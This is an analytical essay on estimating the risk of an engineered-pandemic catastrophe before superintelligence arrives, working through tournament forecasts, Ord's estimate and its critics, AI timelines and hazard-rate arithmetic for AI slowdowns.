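A forecaster can estimate the chance of a natural epidemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza from the historical record since 1600, with some allowance for medicine, travel and changes in how often new diseases appear. Humanity's survival so far gives an upper bound on the risk of extinction by natural disease, and the forecaster can multiply that bound by a stated factor to account for modern conditions.

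Laboratory escapes and small attacks also happen often enough for forecasters to estimate their rates, although secrecy and poor reporting make the counts unreliable. To estimate the risk of a global catastrophe from such events, forecasters have to multiply these rates by further probabilities, most of which will be judgements.

Counting past events cannot provide a usable yearly rate for a global catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, even one that requires only methods that exist today. Such a catastrophe can still be a conventional risk in the 2020 participant's sense. Past events also provide no usable rate for catastrophes from AI-designed pandemic viruses or mirror-image bacteria.

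At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined is below 0.02% over the 15 years from 2020 to 2035, the period around the participant's central dates for ASI. The participant therefore had good reason to ignore natural pandemics. By contrast, 50 years without a global catastrophe from an engineered pathogen only put an upper bound of 59% on the chance of one over the same period. Hardly anyone would believe the chance is that high, but the reasons for rejecting that figure have to come from evidence other than the count of years.

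## Estimating how biological risk changes as technology advances

If dangerous biotechnology is getting better and cheaper, the chance of an engineered pandemic in 2028 will probably differ from the chance in 2058. A forecaster can allow for this by giving each year its own hazard rate. If the rates are h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

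1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires rates, and those for engineered pathogens can't be estimated by counting past events. Most published figures rely instead on judgement, either one author's estimate or a group's median estimate.

### Why the rate might rise or fall

The hazard rate depends on what people can make, how many have access to the methods, and how good the defences are. Suppose 100 groups could make a pathogen capable of causing a global catastrophe, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, and defences would stop half of the outbreaks. The hazard rate is then 0.05% a year. If cheaper tools raise the number of groups to 1,000, the rate rises to 0.5%. If vaccines and surveillance then improve enough to stop 95% of outbreaks, it falls back to 0.05%.

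The timing of such changes can matter as much as the total risk. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk over a century implies a risk of about 0.5% over the first 15 years if the annual risk is constant. If the annual risk starts at zero and rises in a straight line to give the same total, the risk over the first 15 years is about 0.08%.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science would do more good than harm. He worried about a "time of perils", which begins when science and technology let small groups or even individuals engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. In his main model, the yearly risk jumps at that point and stays high until something transforms society, such as very advanced AI. He used a 2022 forecasting tournament to see whether forecasters expected anything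 similar.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biosecurity, partly to find out whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade one another.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. The process typically took each participant dozens of hours.

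The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, notes that good written explanations could also win prizes.

For two of the questions, forecasters estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, one for genetically engineered pathogens and the other for all other pathogens. The table gives the median forecasts from the final round.

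| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

"Not engineered" is a wider category than "natural" because it would also include an unaltered pathogen that escaped from a laboratory or that somebody released on purpose.

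Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussions did not materially change either side's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### From running totals to yearly rates

Each figure in the table is a running total, so the chance by 2050 includes the chance by 2030. Clancy separates the periods with a formula. If P₁ is the chance of a pandemic by the earlier date and P₂ is the chance by the later one, the average yearly rate between them is

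r = 1 − [(1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁)]^(1/years)

He counts from 2023 because the tournament finished near the end of 2022. For the seven years from 2023 to 2030, the experts' forecasts make P₁ zero and P₂ 1.22%, which gives a rate of 0.18% a year. For 2030 to 2050, P₁ is 1.22% and P₂ is 8%. Dividing 0.92 by 0.9878 gives 0.931, the chance of no engineered pandemic in those 20 years, given none before 2030. The twentieth root of 0.931 is about 0.9965, so the rate is 0.35% a year.

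| Pathogen and group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, domain experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, domain experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The experts' figures make engineered pandemics look more like a future-technology risk. Their annual rate for engineered pandemics doubles after 2030, while their rate for other pandemics rises by only about half. The superforecasters' rate for engineered pandemics hardly changes, so a constant 0.05% a year could be used for the whole period. That gives 3.8% by 2100, close to their estimate of 4%.

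This contrast is partly due to scale. Before rounding, the superforecasters' rate rises by about three-quarters, from 0.036% to 0.063%, which is not far from the experts' doubling. Neither group puts the early risk near zero. The experts' rate for the years before 2030, 0.18%, is about three times the superforecasters' highest rate, for 2030 to 2050. If "conventional" means possible in 2023, both groups already treated engineered pandemics of this size as a conventional risk, and the experts expected future technology to add to it.

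Some of the most worried experts did not fit the pattern. To represent them, Clancy tried a forecast of 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After adjustments, the yearly rate begins at about 0.75%, falls to 0.34% and then rises to 0.64%. He suggests this view fits better with a time of perils that has already begun.

Clancy warns against relying too heavily on any of these changes. Most are much smaller than the spread in people's forecasts, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The median of 14 forecasts is halfway between the seventh and eighth highest, so it could move noticeably if one or two people changed their minds. He calls the figures weak evidence for a time of perils and accepts that forecasters may not have expected one.

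### Why the experts' rate falls after 2050

The experts' rate for engineered pandemics drops from 0.35% to 0.05% after 2050, below its initial level. This may be because they expected AI to transform the world by then, or something else to wipe out humanity. Either would leave fewer years in which an engineered pandemic could happen.

Clancy tried to remove this effect. He combined the AI experts' 25% chance of economic growth above 15% in some year before 2100 with a 5.1% chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pathogens, which gave about a 30% chance that the world would no longer resemble the present one by 2100. After this adjustment, their rate still fell by nearly 70%, from 0.41% to 0.13%, compared with a fall of about 86% before it. His method probably overcorrects, because it assumes that if AI transforms the world in 2095, no pandemic could have happened in the preceding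 70 years.

The adjustment is still useful to anyone with a short AI timeline. The raw forecasts already include participants' own guesses about AI, so a forecaster who lowers them again because ASI may come first is partly double-counting that possibility.

Better defences might explain the rest of the fall. Clancy points out that scientists respond quickly to a crisis. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about COVID-19, and researchers ran more clinical trials on it than would be expected from its likely death toll. Forecasters in both groups also thought that an engineered pandemic would very probably leave survivors, who would then have a strong reason to prevent another. But nobody asked the forecasters why they expected the risk to fall, so this is Clancy's interpretation.

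### The gap on extinction

The institute did not ask about the deadliest pathogens in the main tournament because its funders were worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked most participants about them afterwards, in a separate survey without the rounds of debate. The table shows the survey's results for engineered pathogens beside the main tournament's figures for 2100.

| Event caused by an engineered pathogen by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
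|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.85% | 4% | 4.7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

Superforecasters and experts disagreed modestly about how often engineered pandemics would happen and much more about how bad they could get. Dividing the medians implies that superforecasters saw about a 1 in 85 chance that a pandemic killing 10% of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, while experts saw a 1 in 4 chance. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual thought.

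In a survey before the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.1% and the experts put it at 1%. Afterwards, the experts' median was still 1% but the superforecasters' had fallen to 0.01%, so the experts' estimate went from 10 times the superforecasters' to 100 times.

Clancy converts these totals into yearly extinction rates of 0.00016% for the superforecasters (1 in 625,000) and 0.02286% for the experts (1 in 4,375). The experts' rate is about 140 times as high. This ratio is larger than the hundredfold gap in the survey mainly because he adjusted the experts' figure upwards to account for their greater expectation that AI would transform the world.

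These yearly rates also depend on Clancy's assumption that nobody could engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction before about 2037. He therefore spreads the whole risk over the years from then to 2100. He made this assumption to give a strong case for delaying dangerous science, and picked the date himself from a range that fitted the forecasts. A forecaster who used his model to estimate the extinction risk before an ASI in 2035 would get zero, but only because of this assumption.

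### Which group to believe

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He notes that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, which might mean they understood the arguments on both sides better. He also suspects that the experts are generally pessimistic. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, volcano or other non-human cause would kill 10% of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the third least worried, though there is no obvious reason for views on AI to affect estimates of risks like asteroids.

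Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. This makes the superforecasters' skill at predicting others less impressive, because they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together and may simply know how their colleagues think.

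Clancy's other evidence comes from an earlier project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 expected attacks and the low ends to 1.23, and there was apparently one attack. This favours the lower estimates only slightly, because if the true average were 2.75 and attacks were independent, there would still be about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

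By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risk, so the scores give little reason to prefer either group's forecast of extinction.

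Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including that one, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. This is a reason to doubt that 2022 forecasts of biological risk gave enough weight to AI's effect on access. It doesn't show how wrong those forecasts were, and faster AI progress could also bring better defences or an earlier ASI.

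None of the scored questions was about a pandemic killing 1% of humanity. The earliest deadline for that forecast is 2030, and even then the result will probably be weak evidence about which group forecast better. If no such pandemic happens by then, the outcome will fit the experts' 1.22% almost as well as the superforecasters' 0.25%.

A forecaster who shares Clancy's 3 in 4 preference for the superforecasters should still give some weight to the experts' estimate. Weighting the superforecasters' 0.01% by three-quarters and the experts' 1% by one-quarter gives a risk of about 0.26% by 2100, about 26 times the superforecasters' estimate. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the experts are right.

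### Ord's 1 in 30 and its critics

Ord reached his much higher estimate by judgement, without a model or a panel. He gave his reasons in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, *The Precipice*. He cited deliberate design, laboratory escapes and state weapons programmes, and said that the treaty banning biological weapons had a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. He was also worried about how quickly new methods spread. Students in science competitions, he said, were repeating two major breakthroughs in genetic engineering within two years.

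Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, objects that these facts do not justify an estimate of 1 in 30. Sceptical experts already accept most of them, but they do not show how a dangerous laboratory or weapons programme would lead to the end of civilisation. A thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous considered death tolls of up to 80 million, about 1% of humanity, and did not mention existential risk. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but an expert Thorstad quotes says it never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

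Thorstad also denies that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. If he is right, Ord loses his best example of a group with that motive. Thorstad says that even if a group did have the motive, this would not show that better biotechnology would give it the means to act on it.

A reader replied that Ord was forecasting a whole century, and that nobody could yet have empirical evidence of how dangerous amateur biology might be in 2085. It could be far more dangerous than in 2023. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of evidence as proof that the risk is tiny, but it supports Ord's estimate mainly for the later decades. The capabilities that matter before 2035 either already exist or are close enough for specialists to have some idea of them, so Thorstad's demand for evidence is more reasonable for a forecaster with a short AI timeline.

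James Fodor, another critic of the book, lists the separate conditions an extinction-level pandemic would require, and thinks each is unlikely. A pathogen that could kill almost everyone must be biologically possible, and people must learn how to make it. Somebody must want to produce and release it, and be able to do so. Public health measures and medicine must then both fail. To reduce humanity to about 7,000 people, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the population, directly or indirectly. Changing a pathogen to make it worse in one respect may weaken it in another. Its makers could not easily test it in secret, and a state that wanted it as a deterrent could not prove that it worked without helping its enemies prepare. Fodor adds that far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it, so progress in biology should favour defence.

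Dividing the event into five conditions makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't by itself mean the risk is small. If each condition had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total would be 3.1%, close to Ord's estimate. At 10% each, it would be 1 in 100,000. The conditions are also related, because a team skilled enough to make such a pathogen would probably be better than most at getting round medical defences, which raises the chance that the later conditions are met.

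Ord's estimate also covers permanent collapse, which might require far fewer deaths than extinction. Fodor cites some historical evidence on this: population losses of up to 90% in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica did not end civilisation there. But the region had contact with societies that had not suffered such losses, and a pandemic that killed 90% of people everywhere would leave none.

Thorstad and Fodor give good reasons to think that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is too high, and forecasters should not treat it as derived from data. However, their objections do not establish a specific alternative. The estimate is also six years old and predates the AI-written viral genomes and the novice trial of 2025.

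### Comparing forecasts of different events

Other groups have estimated the risk of the worst engineered pandemics. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), a post that was later updated, lists the September 2023 forecasts from a series on catastrophes that Metaculus began in 2018. The table compares these forecasts and the 2008 Oxford conference survey with Ord's figure and the tournament's, and includes each source's figure for AI as a comparison.

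| Source | Event | Runs to | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 2% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | About 2120 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | Population falls by at least 95% | 2100 | 0.07% | 3.39% |

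The estimates cover different periods, which is the easiest difference to correct. At a constant hazard rate, Ord's 3.3% over a century becomes about 2.6% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, and the conference's 2% becomes about 1.7%. If the rate rises over time, Ord's figure for those years should be below 2.6%.

Different definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse, so it should be higher than an extinction-only estimate from someone who agrees with him about pathogens. How much higher is unknown, because he did not divide his 1 in 30 between extinction and collapse. Metaculus counts a disaster that leaves 5% of humanity alive, so its forecasters' figure for extinction alone should be below 0.07%, which would be closer to the superforecasters' estimate than to the experts'. Differences in dates and definitions cannot explain the full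 gap between 0.01% and 2%.

For smaller disasters, the Metaculus figures are much closer to the tournament's. In September 2023 they implied a 1.52% chance that biotechnology would cut the population by at least 10% by 2100. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a similar event a 0.85% chance, and experts gave it 4%. The Metaculus figure had fallen from 2.21% in June 2022. Over the same 15 months, its forecast for an AI catastrophe of that size doubled from 3.06% to 6.16%, and its forecast that biotechnology would cut the population by at least 95% did not change.

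The Metaculus forecasts also have weaknesses. Commenters on Tamay's post point out that the forecasts can be inconsistent with one another because different people answer different questions. Some users joke that they should always bet against extinction, since nobody will be around to collect the points if they lose. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone answering a question about 2100 can expect to collect those points anyway.

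Comparing each source's estimates for biology and AI removes some of the effect of general optimism or pessimism. Ord, the Oxford conference and the tournament's experts all put the risk from engineered pathogens at a third to two-fifths of the risk from AI, although the tournament used different experts for the two subjects. The superforecasters put it at about 1/38 of the AI risk and the Metaculus forecasters at about 1/48. In a forecast dominated by AI, like the 2020 participant's, engineered pandemics would be a large omission by the first three ratios and a very small one by the other two, at least over a whole century.

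## Combining biological risk with an AI timeline

Most published estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics cover the period to 2100 or later. Someone who expects ASI in the 2030s needs instead the chance of a biological catastrophe before ASI arrives. That depends on the hazard rate in each year and on the probability that ASI has not arrived by then.

### The formula

As before, h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazard rates in successive years. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the chance that neither the catastrophe nor ASI has happened by the start of each year. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

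h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

For example, suppose the hazard rate is 0.034% every year, and ASI has a 10% chance of arriving at the end of each year if it hasn't arrived already. At the start of the first year w is 100%, so that year contributes 0.034 percentage points. At the start of the second year w is just under 90%, so that year contributes 0.031 points, and the third contributes 0.028. The total over all years is 0.34%.

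When the rate is small and constant, multiplying it by the expected exposure period gives approximately the total risk. In this example ASI takes ten years on average, and ten times 0.034% is again 0.34%.

The hazard rate has to be the rate in a world without ASI, and estimates of total risk over a century don't quite measure that. Ord's 1 in 30 covers a century in which advanced AI might arrive and change the biological risk. If he expected AI to remove the danger halfway through, the whole 1 in 30 would fall within the first 50 years, and the yearly rate in that period would be about 0.068%, twice what it would be if the risk were spread evenly over the century.

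### An illustration from January 2027

The table spreads Ord's 1 in 30 estimate over the century from January 2020 in two ways. One uses a constant rate of about 0.034% a year. The other uses a rate that starts at zero in 2020 and rises linearly, reaching about 0.005% a year in January 2027 and 0.068% in 2120, for the same total risk. Both patterns illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

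| ASI arrives | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year (January 2028) | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| After 3 years (January 2030) | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| After 10 years (January 2037) | 0.34% | 0.08% |
| After 24 years (January 2051) | 0.81% | 0.31% |
| After 60 years (January 2087) | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 80% chance after 10 years, 20% after 60 | 0.67% | 0.36% |

The rising rate gives such low figures for the early years because the accumulated risk grows with the square of the time since 2020. The exposure period ending in January 2037 starts seven years after 2020 and ends 17 years after it, so it contains 17² − 7² = 240 of the century's 10,000 units of risk, or 2.4%. The 60-year exposure period contains 44%.

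In the last row, ASI will most likely arrive in ten years, but there is a 20% chance that it takes 60. A forecaster who used only the ten-year date would report half the true risk at the constant rate and less than a quarter of it at the rising rate. The late arrival accounts for about 60% of the risk at the constant rate and 82% at the rising rate.

The shortcut also fails when the rate rises. The expected exposure period in the last row is 20 years, but if ASI were certain to arrive after exactly 20 years, the rising rate would give only 0.23%. The difference comes from the decades after 2047, when the rate is higher. A forecaster who averages the dates before applying the rates misses this later risk.

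Under the rising rate, the total depends more on the chance of a very late arrival than on the timing of an early one. Moving the early date from ten years to five lowers the total from 0.36% to 0.32%. Halving the chance of the late arrival from 20% to 10% instead lowers it to 0.22%.

### What current timelines date

Published AI timelines differ by decades, partly because they forecast different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has one of the shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

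An AI like that would not yet be ASI, and the exposure period continues until ASI arrives. In an interview before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, put the chance of ASI by 2029 at about 50%, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

The group's dates have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. As recently as August, he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

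The November change followed a report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check much of the case for the shortest timelines.

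Some people who take the report seriously are less confident about 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the move towards shorter timelines but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A forecaster with a short median can still give a substantial probability to a late arrival. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered both from his model's output, which he thought too confident. Since an Automated Coder should come before ASI, his chance of ASI after January 2035 must have been at least 20% at the time. He has presumably lowered it since, but the project's forecasts assume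 that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using them to estimate biological risk needs to account for the possibility that governments or companies slow AI down, which makes late dates more likely.

Older forecasts put AGI much later. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, according to McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of "transformative AGI" at 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. Their standard is much more demanding, because they require AI and robots that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They accept that superhuman but expensive AI might arrive earlier, and such AI might be enough to prevent or cause a pandemic. So even someone who agrees with them about 2043 could expect a much shorter exposure period.

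The recent record of AI forecasts is a reason to lean towards the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But these comparisons cover capabilities people can already measure, so they are weaker evidence about how long the last steps to ASI will take.

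Late ASI dates can account for most of the biological risk even when a forecaster strongly believes in short timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives ASI a 90% chance of arriving in January 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving in January 2087. With the rising rate, the biological risk is about 0.17%, nearly ten times what it would be if the 2030 date were certain. Over nine-tenths of that risk comes from the 10% chance that ASI arrives in 2087.

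### McAleese's calculation of the cost of delay

If ASI would end most other risks, each year without it prolongs exposure to them. McAleese set out to compare that added risk with the benefit of another year to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human interests.

McAleese took from Ord his figures for state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Over a century, these are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all natural risks. They add up to 0.32%, or about 0.003% a year. He then assumed that a year of alignment research would lower the existential risk from ASI by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year of delay reduces the risk from ASI by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk. McAleese concluded that humanity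 could wait 1,000 years for ASI without accumulating much state risk.

The 0.003% excludes engineered pandemics. McAleese treated them as a step risk, concentrated around the arrival of a new technology, and grouped them with Ord's other estimates for future and unforeseen human-made dangers. Together these risks total about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese thought they were the strongest argument for developing ASI faster, since an aligned ASI that arrived first could help people through the other transitions. But faster development would also leave less time for alignment. He preferred to slow down the other dangerous technologies, so that ASI could arrive before them without its development being sped up.

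Engineered pandemics may not belong with the step risks. McAleese worries that synthetic biology could eventually let anyone cause an existential catastrophe. This danger would continue after the technology arrived. He says that computer hardware cheap enough for anyone to build an ASI would create a world with potentially very high state risk, and the same reasoning applies to biology.

Reclassifying engineered pandemics as a state risk adds about 0.034% a year to the total state risk, raising it more than elevenfold to 0.037%. This is still about a twenty-seventh of the one-percentage-point benefit he expected from delay. Adding all the other step risks, spread evenly over the century, brings the total to about 0.09%, so his conclusion about a single year still holds.

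His claim about 1,000 years does not hold if the annual risk is 0.037% rather than 0.003%, because the risk over a millennium rises from about 3% to about 31%. He expects alignment to take 50 years, so nobody who shares his assumptions would need to wait that long. Still, the difference shows how much the classification of one risk can change a long-range conclusion.

### Whether another year really removes one percentage point

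The one-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. McAleese guessed that an ASI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because he thought the true figure was between 10% and 90%. He also guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to reduce the risk almost to zero. Dividing 50% by 50 years gives a reduction of one percentage point a year. He calls the estimates very uncertain, but argues that they only have to be within a factor of ten of the truth.

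That defence is fair for a one-year delay. If the total state risk is 0.037% a year, a one-year delay reduces existential risk if it lowers AI risk by more than 0.037 percentage points. A forecaster who started from Ord's 10% for AI, and also allowed 50 years, would get a reduction of 0.2 percentage points a year, still more than five times the state risk.

To reverse the result this way, a forecaster has to think the risk from AI is low and the risk from biology is high. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing near-extinction by 2100. Removing that risk over 50 years would lower it by less than 0.008 percentage points a year, which is smaller than the yearly risk of 0.034% from Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. But the superforecasters thought the risk from biology was even lower than the risk from AI. By their figures, the yearly reduction in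 AI risk is roughly 50 times the yearly biological risk.

A bigger problem is that the value of a year of delay may depend on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are far more useful to study. McAleese (2022) similarly wrote that alignment research becomes more relevant as ASI gets closer. Both arguments suggest that a late year of delay is worth more than an early one, which the average over 50 years does not show.

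Delay could also raise AI risk. McAleese points out that computer hardware might become so cheap that many more groups could afford to build an ASI, including groups with no safety team. A war between great powers might make cooperation harder. If either effect were larger than the benefit of the research, his estimate of one percentage point would have the wrong sign, even if its size were right to within a factor of ten.

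### The slowdowns people are asking for

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that if this gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time well, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He did not quantify the reduction.

At the constant rate, one extra year before ASI adds about 0.034 percentage points of risk from engineered pandemics, and two years add 0.068. At the rising rate, the added risk depends on when the extra years fall. Two extra years would add 0.012 points if they started in January 2028 and 0.024 if they started in January 2037.

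These increases in biological risk are small compared with the benefit Amodei hopes for. If AI risk is 10%, the slowdown only has to lower it to about 9.93% to offset two more years of biological risk at the constant rate. On McAleese's assumption, the slowdown would lower AI risk by two percentage points, about 30 times the biological risk it would add.

Others want a much longer slowdown. A plan from the AI Futures Project would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Sözcü describes the aim as moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Those ten years would add about 0.34 points of biological risk at the constant rate, or 0.10 at the rising rate. This increase is large enough to list in a forecast but far smaller than the ten-point reduction in AI risk under McAleese's assumption.

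The disagreement between these proposals is mostly about how fast AI risk would fall. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, a two-year slowdown may leave most of the AI risk in place, but its benefit could still outweigh the biological risk it adds.

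Pausing one part of AI development also doesn't delay ASI by the length of the pause. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If ASI were delayed by the same amount, biological risk would rise by 0.010 to 0.014 points at the constant rate. Lifland expects a six-week delay to a single training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Forecasters should therefore multiply the hazard rate by the delay to ASI, not by the length of the pause.

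### Why the two dates are not independent

The hazard rate and the AI timeline can't simply be estimated separately and then multiplied, because a pandemic can delay AI and AI can make a pandemic more likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic delays transformative AGI beyond 2042. Even a pandemic far short of an existential catastrophe could cause such a delay by killing researchers, disrupting the supply of computer chips and discouraging investment in new factories.

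To reach the 5%, they took several estimates of the risk of severe engineered pandemics and converted each to a period of roughly 20 years. Ord's estimate comes to about 0.6% at a constant rate. They multiplied it by ten, assuming that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone, and got 6%. The other estimates were closer to 2%. They then halved the range of 2–6% to allow for pandemics that come too late to matter, doubled it to allow for better biotechnology and AI, and chose a number between the two results.

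This procedure is rough, and the factor of ten is a guess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add another 5% for natural pandemics, which is probably too high because it is based partly on Marani and colleagues' figures from before the correction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of such delays substantially.

The direct effect on existential risk is small. If a pandemic has a 5% chance of delaying ASI by ten years, the expected exposure period grows by six months, which adds about 0.017 percentage points of risk at the constant rate. However, a severe engineered pandemic would also be evidence that somebody can make dangerous pathogens and is willing or careless enough to release them. The hazard rate during the extra years might therefore be much higher than it was before the pandemic, unless the survivors built much better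 defences.

Other causes of delay could affect the biological risk too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that war delays AGI beyond 2042, and a 30% chance that regulation does. If a great-power war delays ASI, there might also be new biological weapons programmes, whereas governments that delay it by agreeing on strict controls might also have strict controls on laboratories. Since late arrivals can account for most of the risk, a forecaster should ask why ASI would be late before choosing a hazard rate for those years.

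Fast progress in AI could, however, raise the hazard rate while it shortens the exposure period. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought that AI able to match top virologists would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. If the existential hazard rose by the same factor, which is a large assumption, three years of exposure before ASI would carry a risk of about 0.51%, compared with 0.34% for ten years at the original rate. AI may also help people develop vaccines and other countermeasures, so the rate could rise by much less or even fall.

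Ignoring these links can cause errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose ASI is equally likely to arrive in five years or 25, and the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.10% a year. Even with these probabilities fixed, the chance of a biological catastrophe before ASI depends on how the two are linked. If they are independent, it is about 0.9%. If fast AI progress always comes with the high hazard rate, and slow progress with the low one, it is 0.5%. If the long wait comes with the high rate, perhaps because of a war, it is 1.3%.

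A forecaster can deal with this by writing down a few scenarios, each with its own ASI date and hazard rates, applying the formula to each, and averaging the results weighted by each scenario's probability. Three or four scenarios are probably enough, provided ASI arrives late in one of them.

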